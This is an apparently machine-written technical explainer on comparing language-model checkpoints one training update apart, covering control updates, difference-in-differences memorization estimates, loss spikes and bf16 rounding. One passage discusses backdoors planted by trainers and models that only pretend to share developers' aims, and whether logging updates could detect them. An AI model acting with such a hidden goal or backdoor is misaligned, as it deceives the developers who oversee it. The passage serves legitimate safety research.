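# Comparing model checkpoints before and after individual training updates

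## Training updates, checkpoints and what their comparison measures

Comparing a neural network just before and just after a single training update is a way to study how it learns. Training changes a network through a long series of small adjustments, called updates, to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Checkpoints saved immediately before and after an update differ only by that update, so running both on the same inputs shows how it changed the network's outputs and internal activity. Most published work with checkpoints compares states hundreds or thousands of updates apart. When only one update separates them, the researcher can know exactly which data went into the change.

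### Loss, gradient and one update

Language models are the main example throughout. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Trott's *How a model got its weights* uses a sentence about coffee with cream and something else, whose next word is to be predicted. A good model, unlike a bad one, gives "sugar" a high probability there. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a loss of 0.69 nats, and 0.25 to 1.39. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so when the loss falls by 0.01 nats, the probability rises by about 1% of its previous value, whether that was one half or one in a million. This is convenient because a single update changes most probabilities very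 little.

The loss curves that developers watch during training are averages over many thousands of tokens. Trott points out that an average combines things the model may learn at quite different times. The curve can stay flat while the model improves on one sentence and gets worse on another. Researchers therefore compare checkpoints using probes, fixed test inputs on which they measure the model before and after an update.

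The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased a little. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest one, gradient descent, moves every weight against its gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta_t)$$

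Here $\theta_t$ is the pre-update state, meaning all the weights at step $t$, and $\theta_{t+1}$ is the post-update state. The batch is the set of $B$ training examples $z_1, \dots, z_B$ that the optimizer uses in one update, and $g_t$ is the average of their gradients. The learning rate $\eta_t$ is a small positive number that scales the update. The update's displacement is $\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$, which equals $-\eta_t g_t$ for gradient descent.

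From the displacement one can estimate what the update did to a probe without running the second state at all. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, derive the estimate for a single training example; for any displacement it reads

$$\mathcal{L}(z_{\text{probe}}, \theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{probe}}, \theta_t) \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{probe}}, \theta_t)^\top \Delta_t$$

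In a toy network with two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch gradient of (0.5, −0.2) give a displacement of (−0.05, 0.02). If the probe's own gradient is (0.4, 0.3), the change in the first weight lowers the estimated loss by 0.020 nats and the change in the second raises it by 0.006. The estimated net change is −0.014 nats, which means the probability of the right token rises by about 1.4%. Loss change allocation, a method for dividing a loss change among the weights, uses sums of this kind. The estimate is approximate because it treats the loss as a straight line between the two states. If both states are saved, the researcher can measure the change directly by running the probe on each and subtracting.

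Large training runs seldom use the plain rule. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a suite of research language models with Adam, an optimizer with momentum. Momentum mixes earlier gradients into the current update, so the displacement depends on earlier batches as well as the current one.

### Steps, exposures and actions

"One update" can refer to three things of very different size. One is a step, which is a single update computed from a whole batch. In Pythia, a batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens, and all of them contribute to the same change in the weights.

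An exposure is one appearance of an example in a training batch. Under gradient descent, example $z_i$ contributes $-(\eta_t/B)\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta_t)$ to the displacement of the parameters, where $B$ is the batch size. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences, so each sequence's gradient has a weight of 1/1,024, and other sequences may change the same parameters in the opposite direction. Two exposures to the same example can have different effects because the gradient depends on the parameters at the time.

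*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Ren (2025), starts with how learning one example changes a network's prediction on another. Ren splits this effect into three terms: the gap between the network's prediction and the target, the similarity of the two examples as measured through the network, and a normalization term. The prediction gap drives the change, and the other two terms modify it. The thesis then adds up these effects over many steps. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, Ren chose a large learning rate to make the difference before and after the update easier to see, which suggests how small the effect of learning one example can be at an ordinary rate.

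In training that rewards some behaviours over others, an action is something the model does, such as writing an answer or calling a tool. The action doesn't change the model's weights. The weights change only when the training program computes an update from the action and its reward, which may happen much later, more than once, or never if the program discards the action. The two checkpoints being compared therefore have to come from before and after the update, rather than before and after the action. The update will usually draw on many other actions as well.

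### What changed, what the example caused, what the model owes to it

Suppose a batch contains a sentence that gives the founding date of a town, and a probe asks for the date. Across the update, the probe's loss falls by 0.03 nats. This comparison measures the change in loss but doesn't show how much of it came from that sentence. The batch also contained 1,023 other sequences, some of which may have been full of dates, and the optimizer may have carried something over from earlier batches.

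To measure the sentence's effect, the researcher returns to the pre-update checkpoint and computes a control update without the sentence. If the probe's loss falls by 0.03 nats after the real update and by 0.02 nats after the control, the sentence accounts for 0.01 nats of the drop. The total drop can be calculated from the checkpoints before and after the real update, but isolating the sentence's share also requires the control state, which the real training run never passed through.

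The sentence's effect on the finished model is a separate question, because thousands of later updates can reinforce the change, overwrite it or build on it. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that estimate what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained from methods that hold the actual run fixed and estimate how each example affected that specific model. They criticize researchers for commonly confusing the two. Datamodels, a retraining method that Barez and colleagues describe, illustrate the first approach. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts the output on a test input from which examples were present. The sentence's coefficient estimates its average effect across runs, without accounting for the step at which a particular model trained on it. Comparing adjacent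 model states takes the second approach, because it examines the actual run, but it covers only one step.

In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues found that a sequence's place in the training order does not affect the chance that the model memorizes it. According to the 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues, later work with better methods reversed that result, finding that models are more likely to memorize data from late in training and gradually forget earlier data unless it is repeated. If so, a gain of 0.01 nats at step 10,000 is a poor predictor of how much of that gain remains at step 143,000, even with a perfect control.

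### Why look during training at all

A finished model does not show how its structures arose. Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that this misleads researchers, who find a tidy pattern in a trained network, such as a neuron that responds to one kind of input, and tell a story about its purpose. But the pattern may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and have been useful only early in training. It may have mattered only because something else needed it in order to form. Or it may be a side effect that was never useful. In Quanta Magazine (2025), Saphra said that without knowing a model's origins, one does not understand why anything in it works. Experiments on the finished network do not entirely solve this problem. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* notes that work which intervenes on a feature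 and observes a predictable effect still concerns a fully trained model on a given input.

Class-selective neurons are units in a classification network that respond mainly to one class, and they once seemed a promising way to interpret such networks. Ranadive (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that they emerge in the first few passes through the data and then recede quickly, though not completely. Disabling single neurons showed that the network relies on them in that early phase. Suppressing selectivity early in training interfered with training, while suppressing it later had little effect on final accuracy. Someone who examined only the final network would have seen only what was left of these neurons and probably misjudged them. It is not known why the network needs them early in training.

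In Saphra's own example, her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random seeds and found that the results fell into distinct clusters, which generalized differently. The team suspected that training runs were getting trapped in separate regions of the loss surface, but could not tell from the final models alone whether one cluster was just slower runs on their way to the other. Intermediate checkpoints largely supported the team's suspicion. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others did cross over to the cluster that generalized better.

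Observing a model during training is not enough to establish what caused an ability to develop. Induction heads are attention components that continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C A B" the model predicts "C". Barez and colleagues point out that disabling such a head in a finished model shows that the model needs it now, but not that the head's formation produced the model's general ability to learn from its context. Stronger evidence came from changing the architecture so that induction heads could form within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Saphra concedes the point about causation, and also that some simple claims, such as that a neuron fires when a certain property is present, need no training history.

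Saphra proposes only repeating an analysis on several intermediate checkpoints, which don't have to be one update apart. Comparing checkpoints that are one update apart narrows the text that could have caused a difference to a single batch. Two neighbouring late checkpoints of Pythia are separated by 1,000 updates and about 2.1 billion tokens. Barez and colleagues also warn that a feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another, because the network may have reorganized its internal coordinates in between. One small update leaves little room for that. However, it may also show almost nothing. In controlled experiments that the survey reports, an abrupt jump in behaviour came from gradual changes in many attention heads, so an update from the middle of an important transition could look unremarkable.

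Some AI safety researchers argue, more speculatively, that AI companies should record weight changes as they train. A malicious trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, so that no efficient test of the finished network will reveal it. If training itself produced a defect of this kind, for instance in a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, inspecting the final weights would be hopeless. Developers could then look for the defect only in the sequence of updates that built it.

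The argument has two weaknesses. It starts from backdoors that people built deliberately, and it includes no example of ordinary training producing one. It also doesn't follow that individual updates can be understood when their sum can't, because a defect spread over a million updates might not be noticeable in any of them. No detection has been made to support the argument. The accompanying experiments recorded every update of some small language models and found neurons tied to words such as "war", but this finding is interesting for other reasons.

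### Public checkpoints and the gap between them

Until a few years ago, outside researchers had hardly any intermediate checkpoints to study. In 2023, Pythia released 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on public data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints each and tools to reconstruct the contents of every batch. The checkpoints fall at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Only two pairs are one update apart, 0 with 1 and 1 with 2, and by then the model has learned almost nothing. The spacing is close enough for studying slow developments. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), for example, followed groups of components that work together through all 154 checkpoints. Later suites are bigger but have similar gaps. The 7-billion-parameter model of *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained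 on 5.9 trillion tokens in its first stage alone, and the OLMo 3 checkpoints that *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) examined from that stage are mostly 1,000 or more steps apart. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) chose its models partly for their relatively dense checkpoints and still sampled only about every 20 billion tokens, which would be some 9,500 updates at Pythia's batch size. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release with checkpoints from every major training stage, from pre-training to reinforcement learning, which suits comparisons of whole stages.

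A researcher who wants adjacent states from a mature model therefore usually has to make them, either by saving the model before and after an update in a new run or by resuming a published run from a checkpoint. Resuming is practical at moderate scale. The Pythia team reran the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most masculine pronouns in the data changed to feminine ones. Gender bias fell on the benchmark they had targeted.

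## Choosing the comparison and its controls

Resuming a run does more than supply adjacent states. It also lets the researcher compute as many control updates as needed, and the choice of control decides what the comparison measures. The design has five stages:

1. State the question, including the alternative. "Did this sentence teach the model the town's founding date?" and "Did this batch do anything out of the ordinary?" need different controls.
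2. Fix the probes before looking at any results, along with the tokens that count in each probe and the smallest change worth reporting.
3. Choose the control update that supplies the alternative.
4. Replay the real step and the control step from the same saved pre-update state.
5. Run the probes on both resulting states and subtract.

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. A claim is hardly falsifiable if the researcher picks the probes after seeing which ones gave different results, because some probe always does.

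Replaying the real step tests whether the replay works. If the replayed step doesn't arrive at the saved post-update state, there is no reason to trust the control step either. *Plumbline* (2026), which sorts 61 problems in language-model training by what goes wrong, lists five in which a resumed run differed from its checkpoint, for example in the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data or the optimizer's step count. In all five, training continued without raising an error. Changing the number of parallel workers can also affect the result. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), halving that number changed how the program split the same batch, which affected a running average accumulated over the pieces.

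### What a plain before-and-after difference includes

Without a control, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the founding-date sentence from the effects of the rest of its batch and of earlier batches. Earlier batches can contribute a large part of the difference because Adam bases each step on a running average of gradients. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, the current batch's average gradient has a weight of only a tenth in that running average.

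Comparisons without a control are still useful as description. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) ran Pythia checkpoints on one fixed batch and measured how closely each layer's activity resembled its final state. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, nearly all layers came close to their final state within the first 20% of training, while most layers of the 160-million-parameter model remained different for much longer. Layers also tended to settle earlier if their weights used more of the available dimensions. The researchers call this link purely correlational, and they compared checkpoints without changing anything in training.

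### Control updates from the same state

Leave-one-out replay repeats the step without the example. There are two ways to do this, and they answer different questions. Let $g_i$ be the example's gradient, $\bar g_{-i}$ the average gradient of the other $B-1$ examples, and $g_r$ the gradient of a replacement. Under plain gradient descent, the real displacement minus the control displacement is

$$
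\begin{aligned}
\text{example's gradient set to zero:}\quad & -\tfrac{\eta}{B}\, g_i \\
\text{example removed, average over } B-1\text{:}\quad & -\tfrac{\eta}{B}\,(g_i - \bar g_{-i}) \\
\text{example replaced by } r\text{:}\quad & -\tfrac{\eta}{B}\,(g_i - g_r)
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a batch has four examples, and for a single weight the gradient is 2 for the example being studied and 1 for each of the other three. The batch average is 1.25. If the researcher sets the example's gradient to zero and still divides by four, the average drops to 0.75, so the example accounts for 0.5. If the researcher removes the example and divides by three, the average is 1.0, so the example accounts for only 0.25. The second method compares the example with the average of the others, so an example with the same gradient as the others would appear to have no effect.

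Setting the gradient to zero is easy when the training program can mask the loss on chosen sequences. The trainer that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes does this automatically for highly repetitive text. In a real run, either method can also change how the remaining examples affect the update. Many training programs clip gradients, meaning that they scale down the whole batch gradient if it exceeds a limit, so removing one example with a very large gradient can increase the effect of all the others. Large changes in batch size also cause problems with Adam, which scales its steps by a running average of squared gradients. *COPUS* (2026) attributes short loss spikes to this average lagging behind when the batch size and learning rate increase. Removing one sequence in a thousand is unlikely to cause this problem, but removing half a batch might.

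Replacing the example keeps the batch size fixed and lets the comparison isolate a specific feature. The replacement should match the original in length, source and pre-update loss, and differ in the feature under study. If the original gives a town's founding date, replacing it with another town's founding date isolates what the model learned about the first town, while replacing it with a sentence about the same town without a date isolates the effect of the date.

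To find out whether the batch as a whole was unusual, the researcher applies other batches to the same pre-update state. Suppose 200 of them lower the probe's loss by 0.020 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the original batch lowers it by 0.030, that is two standard deviations above the average, and about one batch in 40 would lower the loss at least that much. All these updates start with the same optimizer memory, so its contribution largely cancels in the comparison. A random weight change of the same size gives a cruder baseline.

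The researcher also needs to know how much the measurement varies when the checkpoint stays the same. Evaluating one checkpoint twice shows the numerical noise, which arises because computers round sums and may add the same numbers in a different order. If the two results differ by 0.002 nats, an effect of 0.010 nats is measurable but one of 0.001 is not. Even identical results can contain a rounding error, if it recurs exactly in both evaluations. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, exposed such an error by computing a model's output scores in 16-bit and in 32-bit arithmetic from the same internal activity. The difference between the two sets of scores grew by orders of magnitude before certain training failures, so an early noise check may not hold later in the run.

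### Difference-in-differences

Replay requires the full training state, which outside researchers rarely have. Difference-in-differences, a design from econometrics, needs only measurements on saved checkpoints. It takes the change on texts the model trained on and subtracts the change, over the same period, on comparable texts it did not train on.

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applies the design to memorization, which it defines as the causal effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict it. Let $Y_c(x; g)$ be the log-probability of text $x$ at checkpoint $c$ if the model trained on it at step $g$, and $Y_c(x; \infty)$ the log-probability if it never did. Memorization is $Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty)$, but nobody can observe the second term for a text that was in the training data. Some earlier work counts a text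 as memorized if the model can continue it word for word. This assumes that the model would have failed without training on the text. Lesci and colleagues accept this assumption for long, complex strings, but a model may well complete a short, easy string it has never seen.

They estimate the missing quantity from held-out texts. With bars for averages over each group, the estimator is

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

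The baseline $g-1$ is the model's state before the update, so when $c = g$ the formula describes exactly one update. It gives the average effect for the group, not the effect for any single text.

In an invented example, two checkpoints some distance apart give these average log-probabilities per token, in nats:

| Texts | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen between the two | −2.90 | −2.60 | 0.30 |
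| Comparable, unseen | −2.95 | −2.73 | 0.22 |

The estimated effect of training on the seen texts is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08 nats. The before-and-after difference of 0.30 is almost four times as large, because the model was improving on texts of this sort anyway. Comparing the groups only at the later checkpoint would give 0.13, which includes a 0.05 advantage that the seen texts had from the start. The 0.08 covers only the model's gain on these particular texts, because the subtraction removes anything it learned from them that also helped with the unseen group.

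The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that the seen texts would have gained as much as the unseen ones if the model had not trained on them. Nobody can check this directly, though it helps to see whether the two groups changed by similar amounts between earlier checkpoints. A poor comparison group can bias the estimate in either direction. If the unseen texts are licence notices that the model already predicts almost perfectly, they might gain only 0.02, which raises the estimated effect to 0.28. If they are computer code, on which the model is improving quickly, they might gain 0.35, and the estimate of −0.05 would wrongly suggest that training on a text made the model worse at predicting it.

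Copies are a less obvious problem. If a quarter of the "unseen" texts are duplicates of seen ones and also gain 0.30, the group's average gain rises to 0.24 and the estimate falls to 0.06. The developers of Mellum 2 found duplicates in their data because the loss dipped at regular intervals, 16 times in each training phase. They had sorted the data by a code computed from the text, which put copies at about the same position in each of 16 sections. Removing the duplicates would have been difficult, so the developers left them in and continued training. Copies can also violate the design's other assumption, no anticipation, which says that training on a text has no effect before it happens, because the model may have already learned from an earlier copy.

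Lesci and colleagues prove that parallel trends is a weaker assumption than the one a simple comparison at one checkpoint needs, which is that both groups come from the same distribution. Difference-in-differences is also more precise if texts' scores before and after have a correlation above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, its variance is a fifth of the simple comparison's. The variance should be even lower for adjacent states, since one small update barely changes how texts rank in difficulty.

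They experimented on the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data. Public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so they treated all the batches between two checkpoints as one group, sampled 100 sequences from each group, and compared them with 2,000 held-out sequences. What they call instantaneous memorization, measured at the first checkpoint after training on a text, was stronger early in training than late and tracked the learning rate. This measure probably understates the effect of the update itself, because for some texts the model had gone through almost 1,000 further updates before the measurement.

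Over longer periods, larger models memorized more and forgot less, and the 70-million-parameter model retained nothing measurable. The effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after exposure. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten many of the groups and remembered the last ones best. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the large steps of early training overwrite older information while the small steps of late training preserve it, though they did not vary the learning rate to test this. They suspect that the Pythia paper found no effect of training order because it used different metrics and statistics. The pattern in the 410-million-parameter model also predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model well, so a researcher could pilot a design on a small model with less compute.

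### The same batches at another state

The remaining control uses the same batch but a different starting state. A well-known early case came from PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters whose developers described its training in 2022. The run had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. COPUS reports roughly 20 of them, while *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports dozens.

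According to Molybog and colleagues, the PaLM team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before a spike and skipped some 200 to 500 batches, including those from just before and during it. The spike did not come back. There was also no spike when the team later fed the skipped batches to the model. So neither the skipped batches alone nor the model's state about 100 steps earlier was enough to cause the spike. Molybog and colleagues infer that it came from an interaction between the data and the state of the run.

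The inference is sound only if a restart from the same checkpoint with the same batches spikes again. Otherwise the spike could have been an accident of timing or rounding that any restart would have avoided. The test also covered hundreds of batches at once and changed the weights and the optimizer state together, so it can't separate their effects.

Later work supports the interaction but disagrees about which side matters more. The OLMo 2 team found many long runs of repeated text in batches where their models had spiked, but they also found the same sequences in batches without spikes. A sequence could cause a spike in a larger model and not in a smaller one, or under one ordering of the data and not after a reshuffle. Ignoring such text removed many, though not all, of the spikes in the gradient's size, so the repetition seems to make a spike more likely without determining whether one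 occurs.

Chen and colleagues put more weight on the state. In a small model, they skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restored an earlier optimizer state, but this only delayed the instability. They trained at deliberately high learning rates, which may explain why skipping worked for PaLM but not for them. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), shortening Adam's memory of squared gradients made spikes rarer in a 187-million-parameter model, which suggests that the optimizer helps cause them. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the mechanism behind spikes in large runs as an open problem.

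Some developers now routinely act on the interaction. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, the training program skips an update that causes a spike and returns its data at random to later batches. Outsiders can study one case directly, because LLM360's *K2 Loss Spike 2* provides the checkpoints from a spike and the corresponding normal ones from the restarted run. Most developers don't publish such checkpoints, and the finished model's own history may omit spikes. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), 69% of the spike episodes in the first phase of the largest model's training occurred on branches that the developers later discarded.

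The effect of an ordinary update, measured at one training state, depends on both the batch and that state. To draw conclusions about the example itself, a researcher has to replay it from several checkpoints, each with its own optimizer state.

### Choosing probes

Suppose again that the example gives a town's founding date. Four kinds of probe measure how widely the update's effect generalizes. The exact sentence tests whether the model got better at reproducing the text. A paraphrase, scored only on the date, tests whether the improvement survives a change of wording. A related probe might ask for another town's founding date, and an unrelated one might be a line of arithmetic. If the loss falls by 0.010 nats on the exact sentence, by 0.006 on paraphrases and not at all on other towns, the model learned something about this town. If it falls by 0.010 on all the dates, the model has probably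 just become more likely to predict dates in such sentences. A similar fall on the arithmetic would suggest a general improvement or a measurement error.

Measuring the change on the exact text also tests how sensitive the design is. Lesci and colleagues expect some instantaneous memorization in any normally trained language model, however small, and suggest using it to work out how many texts a study needs. If a study can't detect a change on text the model has just trained on, finding no change on paraphrases is weak evidence that none occurred.

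One paraphrase is not enough, because a prediction can depend on a single word of context. During a spike, one of Chen and colleagues' models had a loss of 610.0 nats on the last part of the word "Commandery". When they replaced the preceding token with a comma, the loss on the same target fell to 12.7 nats. This is an extreme case, but averaging over several wordings takes little extra compute.

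### Many updates and many probes

A thousand probes measured across one update can describe that update precisely, but they cover only one update. To estimate the usual effect of a kind of exposure, the researcher has to repeat the comparison at many steps, each with its own control, and treat each step as one observation. If the effect varies between steps with a standard deviation of 0.020 nats, 25 independent steps give an average with a standard error of 0.004, which is enough to distinguish an effect of 0.010 from zero. Measuring the same probe at 25 consecutive checkpoints after one exposure shows how the effect of that exposure develops, but it does not count as 25 observations because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. Following the effect for thousands of steps requires long forked runs.

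Searching through many probes produces false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 probes will appear to respond to an update that affected none of them. Picking the largest change is worse. If chance alone moves each probe independently with a standard deviation of 0.005 nats, the largest of 1,000 changes will typically be around 0.016 nats, which is more than the real effect in the example above. Choosing the most dramatic updates from a long run has the same problem, and their effects will usually look smaller on a second try.

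The simplest remedy is to use one set of updates to find promising probes and a fresh set to test them. When all the results matter, the significance threshold has to account for how many there are. Lesci and colleagues analyzed the first pass through the data by estimating memorization for 95 groups of batches at every checkpoint from each group's exposure onwards, which gives 4,560 estimates per model. At the 5% threshold, about 228 of these would look significant even if the model had memorized nothing. They therefore computed simultaneous confidence intervals, which are wide enough that all of them contain their true values with the stated probability, and reported a memorization effect only where the interval excluded zero.

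## Saving both states accurately

All of these designs start from saved states, and careless saving can hide the effect being studied. At the learning rates common in reinforcement learning, one update changes a typical weight by a few hundredths of a percent. The 16-bit format in which developers usually run their models can't represent a change that small, so two 16-bit copies may match on 99% of the weights even though nearly all of them changed. To avoid this, the researcher saves the 32-bit weights, along with enough of the training state to repeat the step.

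### What to save

Measuring a displacement requires only the weights before and after the update, but replaying the step, which every control update depends on, requires everything that went into computing it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) list that state in *ReplayAudit*, for a system that lets a client check whether a hired provider did the agreed training. They warn that a run restored without its optimizer averages can diverge from the original even though its weights look plausible. The table adds the settings that affect the size of the step.

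| Save | Why |
|---|---|
| Master weights, before and after | These are the 32-bit weights that the optimizer changes |
| Both Adam moments, before | Adam computes its step from these running averages of the gradients and their squares |
| Optimizer's step counter | Adam corrects both averages for having started at zero, by an amount that depends on the step number |
| Learning-rate schedule and the position in it | They set the learning rate for this step |
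| Batch contents and order | The split among workers and into smaller pieces matters as well as the tokens |
| Random states, on every worker | They fix random choices such as dropout, which switches off some units at each step |
| Clipping limit | It decides whether the program scales the gradient down |
| Loss-scaling factor | It can decide whether an update happens at all |

Researchers use loss scaling mostly with fp16, a 16-bit format with a narrow range. The program multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't round to zero, then divides the gradients by the same factor before the update. If a scaled gradient overflows, the program usually skips the update, and the two saved states are identical. They are also identical if the researcher keeps a reference to the weights instead of copying them, because most optimizers overwrite the weights in place.

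Each weight's number format is worth checking while the program runs, because it can be misjudged from the code alone. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, read the code of SmolVLA, a robot-control model, and at first judged its default storage safe. But at runtime, the program held 96.6 million of the 99.9 million trainable weights in 16 bits, with no master copy.

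### Checking the replay

The test of a replay is how closely its displacement $\Delta'_t$ matches the saved displacement $\Delta_t$. The relative error is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lVert \Delta'_t - \Delta_t \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_t \rVert}$$

The comparison has to use displacements. Suppose every weight is 0.01 and the update adds 0.000003 to each. A broken replay that made no update would match the saved post-update weights to within 0.03%, even though its error by the formula would be 1, or 100%. The 32-bit format is precise enough for this check, since its values near 0.01 are about $9 \times 10^{-10}$ apart, or 0.03% of the step.

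Exact replay is possible. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so their result doesn't establish that a full training run across hundreds of machines can also be replayed exactly. Changing the hardware can also change the result. When Singh repeated a robot-training run with the same seed on a different model of graphics processor, the success rate fell from 52.2% to 48.2%, a difference about as large as that from changing the seed.

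The acceptable error depends on the size of the effect. A single sequence can account for only about a thousandth of the displacement, so a random replay error of 1% would hide it. If the replay produces the same slightly wrong result every time, as it may on different hardware, the researcher can cancel much of the error by subtracting the control from the replayed step rather than the saved one.

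A matching replay confirms only the step it covers. Xia and colleagues point out that a training program can compute a step correctly from a state that was already corrupt.

### How rounding hides an update

The usual 16-bit format for training language models is bf16 (bfloat16). It has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction, which gives 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next. The distance between neighbouring values therefore grows with the weight:

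$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

For a weight near 0.01 that receives steps of 0.000003 in one direction, the rounding works as follows:

1. The weight lies between $2^{-7}$ (about 0.0078) and $2^{-6}$ (about 0.0156), so neighbouring bf16 values are $2^{-14}$ apart, or about 0.000061.
2. The bf16 value nearest to 0.01 is 0.010010, and the next one up is 0.010071. If the master weight starts at 0.010010, it rounds back to that value until it passes the midpoint, 0.0000305 higher.
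3. Ten steps move the master weight by 0.000030, just short of the midpoint. The eleventh takes it across, and the bf16 copy jumps to 0.010071.

Someone comparing bf16 copies would see no change in this weight after each of the first ten updates, then a change at the eleventh about 20 times as large as the actual change in that update. They would attribute to the eleventh batch movement that mostly came from the ten before it.

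A weight that starts at an exact bf16 value must change by between 1/512 and 1/256 of its size before its bf16 copy changes, depending on where it lies between two powers of two. Real weights seldom move in one direction at full speed, so their bf16 values take longer to change than in the example. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) estimates that this takes 50 to 200 steps for a drifting weight in a 1.7-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. As the learning rate decays towards zero, the bf16 copy stops changing while the master weights continue to change.

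In the example, the first ten updates don't show in the bf16 copy, but the master weight keeps them. Without a master copy, the optimizer adds each step directly to the bf16 weight. The sum 0.010010 + 0.000003 rounds back to 0.010010, so the weight would stay the same even after a million such steps. Two bf16 checkpoints one update apart look the same in both cases, so the researcher can find out whether the update was kept only from the training program's settings or a saved master copy.

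### How much disappears from view

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model with five reinforcement-learning set-ups, saved it before and after each update, and measured the changes in both 32-bit and bf16. On average, 99.4% to 99.7% of the 32-bit master weights changed per step, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bf16 values did. In one of the set-ups, changing only the format raised the share of changed values to 2.4% in fp16, which has three more bits for the fraction than bf16, and lowered it to 0.07% in an 8-bit format.

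In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 400 steps, at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. About 99% of the parameters had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. The updates were small everywhere rather than concentrated in a few places. Adam's steps are usually no larger than about the learning rate, and the median weight in these models was between 0.010 and 0.018, much like the worked example. Even across eight updates, more than 98% of the values were unchanged.

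*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared the 32-bit and bf16 changes weight by weight in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Only 1.27% of the parameters that changed in 32 bits also differed between consecutive bf16 checkpoints. For virtually all the others, the change was less than half the distance between neighbouring bf16 values. Even in 32 bits, 14.9% of all parameters didn't change, a much larger share than in Hu and colleagues' runs. Some of these may be in the model's vocabulary table, where the entries for tokens that never appeared in training get no gradient. Overall, about 1.1% of the bf16 values changed.

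This depends on the learning rate, not on rewards as such. Developers use small learning rates in reinforcement learning because larger ones make training unstable. At $10^{-4}$, a rate typical of pre-training, a single full-sized step would move the weight in the example past at least one bf16 value.

### Updates lost for good

Singh studied training without a master copy in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Nine of 12 open codebases for training these models had a default or documented recipe that stored trainable weights in bf16 with no 32-bit copy. Singh trained SmolVLA and a larger model, π0.5, to handle objects in simulation. For the runs without a master copy, he copied the weights before every hundredth step and counted how many the step left unchanged. With all of SmolVLA's trainable weights in bf16, a step at the default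 learning rate of $10^{-4}$ left 79% to 99% of them unchanged, because most of Adam's steps were much smaller than the learning rate. With a 32-bit copy, at most 0.2% stayed the same.

Each run then made 500 attempts at the tasks. The table compares full 32-bit storage with a widely used recipe that keeps most weights in bf16.

| Model | Learning rate | Success, mostly bf16 | Success, 32-bit copy |
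|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | $10^{-4}$ (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | $10^{-5}$ | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
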